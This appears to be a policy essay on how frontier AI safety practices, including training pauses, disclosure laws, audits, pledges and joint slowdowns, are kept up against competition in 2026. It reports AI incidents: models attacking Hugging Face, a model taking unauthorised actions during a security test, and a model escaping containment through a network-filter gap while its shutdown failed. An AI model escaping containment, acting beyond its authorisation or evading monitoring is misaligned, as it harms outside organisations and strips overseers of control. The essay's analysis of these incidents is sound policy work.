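Anthropic has disclosed that technical errors exposed some of its models' reasoning to the process that scored them during training. Competition doesn't seem to have caused these errors, except perhaps by leaving less time for checks. But outsiders learned about them only because Anthropic reported them, so the norm against exposing reasoning in this way could weaken without outsiders noticing, in the way Bicchieri describes.

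A developer also benefits from being able to read its models' plans, so it has a selfish incentive to protect this ability. That incentive could disappear if a rival found a much more capable kind of model that reasons without words. Outside evaluators with access to training records could check whether companies still avoid shaping the reasoning during training.

### The slowdowns of 2026

The strongest evidence that companies will hold back comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their training twice.

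| Announced | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | An attack by its models on Hugging Face, and a coming model's hacking ability |
| Around September 1 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model's escape from a restricted environment |
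| November 30 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next generation of models, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported OpenAI's first pause on August 18, but 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already halted some work on August 7. OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI's framework contains a competitor clause, but the framework also led the company to stop valuable work while its rivals were still training.

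Anthropic's summer pause is more surprising, because the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's explanation was that the model had started out believing it was in a simulation and kept believing this despite evidence that it was on the live internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

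OpenAI's September pause followed another containment failure. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in a network filter and escaped its restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The mechanism that should have shut the model down also failed, so OpenAI's August measures were evidently not enough.

Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the four that the company describes as proactive rather than a response to an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training until at least January. The company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Some reports, such as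 Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describe a pause in releasing new models. A pause in releases hurts sales immediately, whereas a delay in training hurts them months later, if at all.

Anthropic's policy still requires two kinds of delay, but neither seems to explain the one in November. OpenAI and Google both announced strong new models that autumn, so Anthropic would have had trouble showing that it had a clear lead, and it had little way of proving that all its competitors were safe. Its promises were a poor guide to its conduct, since the old promise led to no announced pause in more than two years, and Anthropic paused twice within ten months of dropping it.

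### What made holding back affordable?

The pauses in August and September were partly in the companies' own interest. A company whose models break into other businesses risks lawsuits, regulation and losing customers, so it would want to repair its test environments before continuing even if nobody expected it to. The November delay depended more on other people's expectations. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from safety researchers, some of whom had broken with the company. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

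Both companies also protected the products they were about to sell. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the August pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, the same week it announced its pause. OpenAI also used some of the computing power freed up by the August pause to run smaller experiments that studied its models' behaviour and tested its safeguards.

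Some of the measures that accompanied the pauses may burden companies more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, and later reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A rival that keeps similar staff on product work gains an advantage for as long as the transfers last.

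Anthropic's strong finances help to explain its willingness to hold back. 刘 reports that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and was earning at an annual rate of over $65 billion by the end of July. By Shleifer's reasoning, a company doing this well can afford more restraint. But OpenAI paused first, though its position was much weaker. Its revenue for the quarter was $6.7 billion, its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. Healthy finances therefore weren't necessary for a short pause, though OpenAI might not be able to afford a long one.

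The two companies' summer pauses were only weeks apart, so neither fell far behind the other. This looks like conditional cooperation, but both companies had had similar incidents and might have paused anyway. They were also preparing to go public. Nolan wrote in September that they appeared to be competing to show who was more attentive to safety, without slowing so much that they lost customers.

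Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its six-week delay in November. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests shareholders didn't expect the delay to cost much, but one day's price is weak evidence. Some investors may have been buying because of rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Outsiders also can't be sure that a company paused for the reason it gives. Commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that laboratories might use safety as an excuse when training runs had gone badly, or use a pause as marketing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

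In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) presents the company's record as evidence for a race to the top. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its good practices spread partly through recruitment. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

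Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that aren't obvious. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. Pressure from recruiting seems better suited to spreading practices that staff notice and like than long delays, which also hold up their own work.

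Anthropic's latest proposals give a rough idea of how much it will hold back on its own. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Until its rivals have to wait too, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

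## What changes when a norm becomes law?

The laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed by December 2026 mostly concern disclosure. They largely require all the big companies to do what some already did. No law yet requires the wait that Amodei proposes before developers use a powerful new model to build the next one.

### What the laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. A large developer must now publish a framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do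 this in a system card released no later than the model. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in March 2025 would probably be illegal today, assuming the model used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

The law covers less than a typical system card. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Disclosures about sycophancy or dishonesty, like those xAI made about Grok, remain voluntary. The duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face might not have qualified.

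New York's law copies most of this but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, which large developers must register with and pay for. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that ban with disclosure duties.

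The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an audit requirement. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the company's published documents and checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe.

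The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that spells out one way to comply. Signatories report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office and must usually bring in outside evaluators. They also agree not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. The full reports aren't public, so rivals can't learn much from them.

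| Law | Main duties | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, summarise risk tests, report incidents | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus registration | The same, for models developed or used in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
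| Illinois SB 315 | Register and report incidents | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework, undergo yearly audits | Large developers only | The same | January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Generally, models trained with more than 10^25 operations and offered in the EU | 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

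The law therefore covers publishing evaluations and has begun to cover outside evaluation. California and New York require a company only to describe how it uses outside evaluators, so a company could lawfully report that it used none. No law requires companies to train researchers or to share safety research beyond what appears in these reports. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might eventually help researchers outside the companies, but the state would provide it rather than the companies.

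The state laws don't directly require restraint, but California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A promise to halt development is therefore enforceable while it remains in the framework. The company can remove it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How a law holds up the floor

A legal duty can preserve a practice after the norm behind it has weakened, because a company that drops the practice risks a penalty. In the earlier five-company example, complying was worth 4 to a company, plus 3 for each rival that also complied. If complying costs 9, an expected penalty of 5 makes it worthwhile even for a company whose four rivals have all defected. At a cost of 17, the norm failed even if everyone started out complying. An expected penalty of 1 is then enough to keep all five complying, and 13 is enough to make a company comply when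 none of its rivals do.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the state catches one violation in ten, it needs a fine of 50 to produce an expected penalty of 5.

California's fines are tiny by this standard. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of that size might persuade a company to publish a summary it has already mostly written, but not to delay a profitable model. The EU could fine a company with those sales almost $2 billion. A company that breaks the law may also face bad publicity, worried investors and private lawsuits, which could cost it far more than California's fine.

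A law also helps outsiders apply pressure, because a critic such as Samuel Marks can now point to a statute. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers or violations, which matters for practices outsiders can't observe, such as how a company tests models it uses only internally.

### When a fine weakens the motive

A penalty can also make people less willing to do what they previously did out of a sense of obligation. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four continued without one.

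Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice their original level. They didn't rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine in week 17, parents kept coming late just as often.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have started to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy. Or they may previously have worried about what the centre would do to a parent who was often late, and then learned that the worst consequence was only a small fine. Both explanations depend on the fine being small, and it was less than 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels.

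A weak law can be worse than no law if it makes people admire companies less for complying. Suppose a law gives each of the five companies an expected penalty of 2 for not complying, but reduces the approval a company earns by complying from 3 to 1 for each complying rival. At a cost of 9, the norm now survives only one defector, whereas without the law it survived two. If the approval disappears completely, complying is worth only 6 and all five companies stop.

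Other experiments suggest when this is likely to happen. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received no payment per answer got about 28 right on average. Those who received a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse, averaging 23, while those who received a full shekel averaged almost 35. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) found that a mild penalty raised contributions to a shared project much more when the participants had voted for it than when the experimenters had imposed it.

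AI law has features of both kinds. California's maximum fine is low, and a company can know it in advance, as the parents did. But some companies supported the rules. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. A company also can't pay the fine and carry on as a late parent could, because a violation invites further investigation. The law seems most likely to displace the parts of a system card that go beyond the legal minimum, because a company may come to regard the minimum as all that anyone can reasonably expect.

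### Clinical trials as a precedent

Medical research made a similar shift from expectation to law. Drug companies and universities used to decide for themselves which trials to make public, so doctors heard too much about successes. A 1997 US law required sponsors to register trials for serious diseases, but many didn't comply. In September 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers hadn't registered publicly in advance.

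The journals' registration requirement worked quickly. Deborah Zarin, Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide (2005) reported that the number of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, rose from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, as the journals' deadline passed. The editors had no legal authority, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals.

In 2007, Congress extended the duty to register to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to post results for many of these trials in the registry, normally within a year of finishing them, and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. No such results database existed before the law, so the nearest baseline is publication in journals. Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) found that 46% of 677 completed trials in the registry had appeared in a journal.

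Most sponsors missed the new deadline. Andrew Prayle and colleagues (2012) found that 22% of the trials that had to report had done so within a year, compared with 10% of similar trials that didn't have to. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and found that only 13% had posted results within a year, and 38% by September 2013. The government clarified the rules in 2017, and reporting improved. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials due under the clarified rules, 41% reported on time and 64% reported eventually.

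Weak enforcement is an obvious explanation. When DeVito and colleagues published their results, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never fined anyone for missing the deadline. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law.

But even without being fined, some sponsors complied much better than others. In Anderson and colleagues' study, companies reported 17% of their trials on time, while universities and similar sponsors reported about 6%. Constance Zou and colleagues (2018) looked only at trials supporting the FDA's approval of new psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had registered 64% of the trials that predated the law and posted results for 10%. They had done both for every trial that came under the law. These companies needed the FDA's approval to sell their drugs, so they had good reason to maintain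 a good relationship with it.

There is little sign that the law displaced researchers' own motives, since trials that were legally required to report did so more often than trials that weren't. The greater danger was that sponsors would ignore a law that nobody enforced. AI developers resemble the drug companies more than the universities, because they are large businesses with lawyers and products to sell. But they don't depend on a regulator as drug companies do, because no American regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release.

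Trial reporting is also easier to check. Anyone can look up when a trial ended and whether its results are in the registry. An outsider can tell just as easily whether an AI company published a report on time, but not whether the report summarizes the company's tests accurately.

### Early signs from AI companies

Anthropic has responded to its new legal duties by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it meets them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Zhu found that the compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. Readers therefore can't check the changes the company describes, though they can still compare old versions of the voluntary policy. The changelog goes beyond California's law, which requires companies to justify changes but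 not to list them.

Companies have a good legal reason to keep their voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so an ambitious promise there creates a legal risk that a modest one doesn't. With two documents, a company can keep ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it misses one, and put as little as possible into the binding framework. SB 53 still constrains the voluntary policy somewhat, because it also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

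The first public accusation under SB 53 shows why a company might prefer vague wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only in narrower circumstances, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". If ambiguity protects a company from a penalty, other companies have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks too.

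Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than others in the 2025 Transparency Index, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. But the Code may not explain the difference, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that were already fairly open had less to lose by signing. The Code was also only a few months old, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. A better test is whether signatories became more open after signing, and the early evidence isn't encouraging. Mistral, which signed, and Meta, which refused, both scored far lower in 2025 than the year before, partly because the Index had become stricter.

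Serious enforcement began after the incidents of summer 2026. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Office of the Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). That legal idea is far older than SB 53, so older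 laws as well as new AI laws can make careless testing expensive.

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' attacks on other organisations, which Euronews describes as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). If it doesn't apply, the EU's rules would not cover some of the most dangerous work.

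By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public finding that any developer had broken these laws. There was also little sign that companies had started doing only what the law requires. Google's longest safety report, the arrival of evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the pauses in training all came after SB 53 took effect and went beyond its requirements. Incidents and share sales probably explain much of this, so companies may still cut back to the legal minimum when those pressures ease.

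### Immature methods and smaller developers

One objection to these laws is that they fix methods in place before anyone knows which ones work. If a law required every developer to run a particular alignment test, companies would train their models to pass it, and they might keep running it after researchers had found a better one.

The state laws mostly avoid this by letting each company choose its own tests and thresholds and requiring it to publish and follow them. But a weak framework can then be as lawful as a strong one. The EU relies more on its Code, which officials can update without changing the Act.

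The problem is more serious for audits, because Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours outside audits but warns that they could become a checkbox exercise. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The paper calls for a body that accredits auditors and can remove bad ones, and for audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example because the company has changed the model. Illinois requires neither, but it gives developers until 2028 to prepare, and paying customers may help the profession to develop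 standards.

The other common objection is that such laws burden small companies and those that let people download their models. In California, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. The heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but the penalty in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to large developers. The three laws are also similar enough that a company can do much of the compliance work once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as following the same core template.

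The EU's rules cover smaller models and companies than California's. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes that the EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's and that the EU sets no minimum revenue. The objection is therefore stronger in the EU, although the Code allows simpler procedures for small companies.

Developers of downloadable models can't withdraw a model once people have it or monitor copies that run on other people's computers, so they may never hear of an incident. However, they can test a model before release as well as anyone else, and testing matters more when a release is irreversible. This supports giving them different rules after release, but not exempting them from testing or publishing results.

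Exemptions can also let some frontier developers escape the minimum standard. A developer with little revenue could release a frontier model for free and avoid most of the compliance costs its larger rivals bear. A company that learns to train equally capable models with less computing power could fall below the state laws' computing threshold. California's legislature foresaw both problems. In SB 53, it instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, and acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day need a separate law.

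## Which practices need a collective mechanism, and which kind?

Collective mechanisms are arrangements that bind or pay several companies at once, such as laws, industry bodies, shared funds or treaties. They are slow to set up and a bad one can do harm, so it makes sense to reserve them for practices that companies wouldn't keep up otherwise.

### Four tests

To judge whether a practice needs a collective mechanism, it helps to know how far it sets a company back against its rivals, which isn't the same as its cost in dollars. Anthropic's fellowships have cost roughly $25 million without delaying any product, while a two-month delay could lose it customers for years. It also helps to know how much of that disadvantage is offset by the practice's benefits to the company, and whether outsiders can see a breach, since nobody can criticise or fine a company for something they don't know about.

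The remaining test is whether one defector spoils the result for everyone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each owner builds the stretch of dike on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how safe the whole island is. Other public goods depend on the single best effort. If one company invents a good safety test and publishes it, everyone can use it, even if no other company publishes anything.

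Restraint can be like the dike, depending on what a company that refuses to hold back does with its advantage. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, so the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If all five hold back enough to cut their individual risk to 0.5%, the total falls to 2.5%. If one refuses and stays at 2%, the total is 3.9%, so the other four still achieve most of the benefit. But the company that refuses may take the lead, with the most powerful models and the weakest safeguards. If its own risk rises to 8%, the total is 9.8%, slightly worse than if nobody had held back.

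Nobody seems to have scored the five practices on these tests, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each practice. Someone who weighs that evidence differently could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Practice | Cost against rivals | Private return | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does one defector spoil it? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing evaluations | Low to moderate | Moderate | They can see a missing document but rarely a misleading one | No | Common legal minimum |
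| Sharing safety research and tools | Low for warnings and tests, high for methods that also improve the product | Low to moderate | Hardly ever | No | Shared funding and clear permission to cooperate |
| Training safety researchers | Low | Fairly high | Yes | No | Money rather than rules |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Moderate, mainly from leaks | Moderate, but high after a scandal | They can see a refusal but not an unjustified redaction | Partly | Required access, plus a public body that sees the redacted evidence |
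| Restraint | High | Low, except after an accident | They can see a release but hardly ever a training run | Often | Binding rules with verification |

Publishing evaluations is so little burden that most American developers already do it, so a rule mainly has to stop them from leaving out unflattering details. A common minimum could require every developer to name the exact model version it tested, describe the test settings and give the previous model's score on the same test.

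A law or norm requiring companies to publish safety research would work badly, because a regulator can't order a company to publish a discovery the regulator has never heard of, and nobody can shame the company for withholding it. It's easier to fund research on the condition that the results are public, and to remove legal worries for companies that want to share.

Training people needs no protection from defectors, because a company that trains nobody is free riding on the others' work but doesn't undo it. Training is short of money and mentors, and a legal duty to provide it would probably produce some very poor courses.

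Outside evaluation falls in between. If one developer refuses to admit evaluators, they can still learn just as much elsewhere, but that developer's own risks remain unexamined, and the most careless developer is the most likely to refuse. Requiring access would fix that, but addressing excessive redaction would also require someone with no commercial stake to review what the company removed.

Restraint does worst on almost every test. The pauses of 2026 were short, and the companies had selfish reasons for most of them, so the pauses provide little evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year while a rival was catching up.

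### Pledges

The most prominent pledge so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

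- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

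The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of the practices, though not always successfully. For example, OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, but the model that attacked Hugging Face got past it.

The accord has no penalties, though its text says that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed to regard the matter as settled.

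A pledge like this can still help, because people cooperate more readily when they expect others to. In the earlier example of five companies, five signatures might convince a company whose costs were 9 that enough others would comply, but they would not lead companies to adopt a practice that costs 17. The accord mostly concerns cheaper practices.

It calls for auditors who report to the company's own board, so the public may learn little from them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which also had no penalties, is a discouraging precedent.

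Even so, a public promise may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. But federal regulators seem unlikely to sue a company for breaking an accord that the president presented as an alternative to regulation.

### An industry standards body

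On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body with more authority. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. FINRA is a private nonprofit that almost every American firm selling securities to the public has to join. Under a federal agency's supervision, it writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them.

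The AI version would get most of its money from the industry, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would design tests for dangerous abilities and for deception, and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to run the tests that concern national security. It would also decide which models count as frontier models, using regularly updated benchmarks.

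At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models, including foreign and downloadable ones, would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". Less capable models would be exempt.

Such a body would solve some problems that outside evaluators now have. It could keep its tests secret, so developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could compare companies on the same test. And 30 days is much longer than outside testers had with Claude Mythos 5.1 or OpenAI's o3.

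However, FINRA's power comes from the law. A brokerage it expels can no longer deal with the public, while a developer that skipped the voluntary AI review would lose only some goodwill. The proposal therefore depends on the review becoming mandatory, and Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough for that. A review before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during training or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

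Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a standards body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay prompted these talks and that they began before the alarming incidents of early September. Elon Musk suggested that companies, including three or four Chinese ones, should instead test each other's models before release. That would be quick to organise, since the companies already have the staff, but each would give its rivals an early look at its next product, and those rivals would have an interest in finding fault with it.

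Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change what companies do. She said the testers also need agreed ways to measure safety, someone outside the company to tell when a model fails, and a rule that the company must fix the fault. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let in outside evaluators.

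Sacks has attacked the idea of any regulatory agency for AI as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China wouldn't accept the same constraints. The worry about queues is reasonable, because at the pace Google set with Gemini 4 Argon and its successor, even a 30-day review that finished on time could take longer than the gap between two models. That delay would be an advantage for people who want AI to develop more slowly.

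### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also promise to hold back on the condition that its rivals do the same. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Such a promise is easy to make because the company gives up nothing until its rivals hold back too.

A promise that takes effect only if everyone signs can also succeed where a norm fails. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company that holds back loses 17 but gives each of the five companies, including itself, a benefit of 4. No company will hold back alone, since it would end up 13 behind. If all five sign the promise, each gains 20 and loses 17, ending up 3 ahead. No company can free ride by refusing to sign, because a refusal cancels the arrangement.

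The weakness is that any company can veto the promise. Letting it take effect with four signatures would avoid this, but at a cost of 17 those four would each receive 16 and lose 1. At a cost of 14 they would each gain 2, so the promise would be worthwhile with four signatures, but the company that stayed out would gain 16, compared with the 6 it would get by joining. Every company would want to be the one left out, and they might never agree on who it should be.

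Once a promise is in force, a company also gains by cheating. If the cost is 17 and four companies keep the promise, the fifth gets 3 by keeping it too, but 16 by secretly carrying on. Each company therefore has to be able to check the others. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic wants any pause to include several well-resourced developers in more than one country, with agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

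Felstead describes one scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and other developers stop working on similar models once they are notified. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work when the models meet agreed safety standards. They wouldn't have to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is in general, only about what counts as a failed test.

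Support for a joint slowdown grew quickly in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff who signed the July letter on slowing frontier development included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the expected acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Many investors have a reason to oppose a slowdown, because AI data centre construction is, according to Axios, the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

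On September 12, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

Someone can agree with an essay without promising to hold back on stated terms. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, but no company paused. In 2026, however, the people asking for a slowdown run the companies, and evaluators now work inside two of them. METR's staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could probably tell whether a large training run had stopped. Nobody is in a similar position in China or, as far as outsiders know, at xAI or Meta.

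Amodei's plan has three steps: companies admit evaluators, democratic governments and industry then govern the pace of development together, and the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first and people would wait longer for its benefits.

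### Shared funds and insurance

Researcher training and basic safety research mostly need steady funding that doesn't depend on a single donor. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from its four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund was useful but tiny compared with what those companies earn. A levy of 0.1% on revenue would raise about $65 million a year from Anthropic and $27 million from OpenAI, at the rates they reported in mid-2026. The combined total of about $92 million is more than four times what MATS received in cash donations in 2025.

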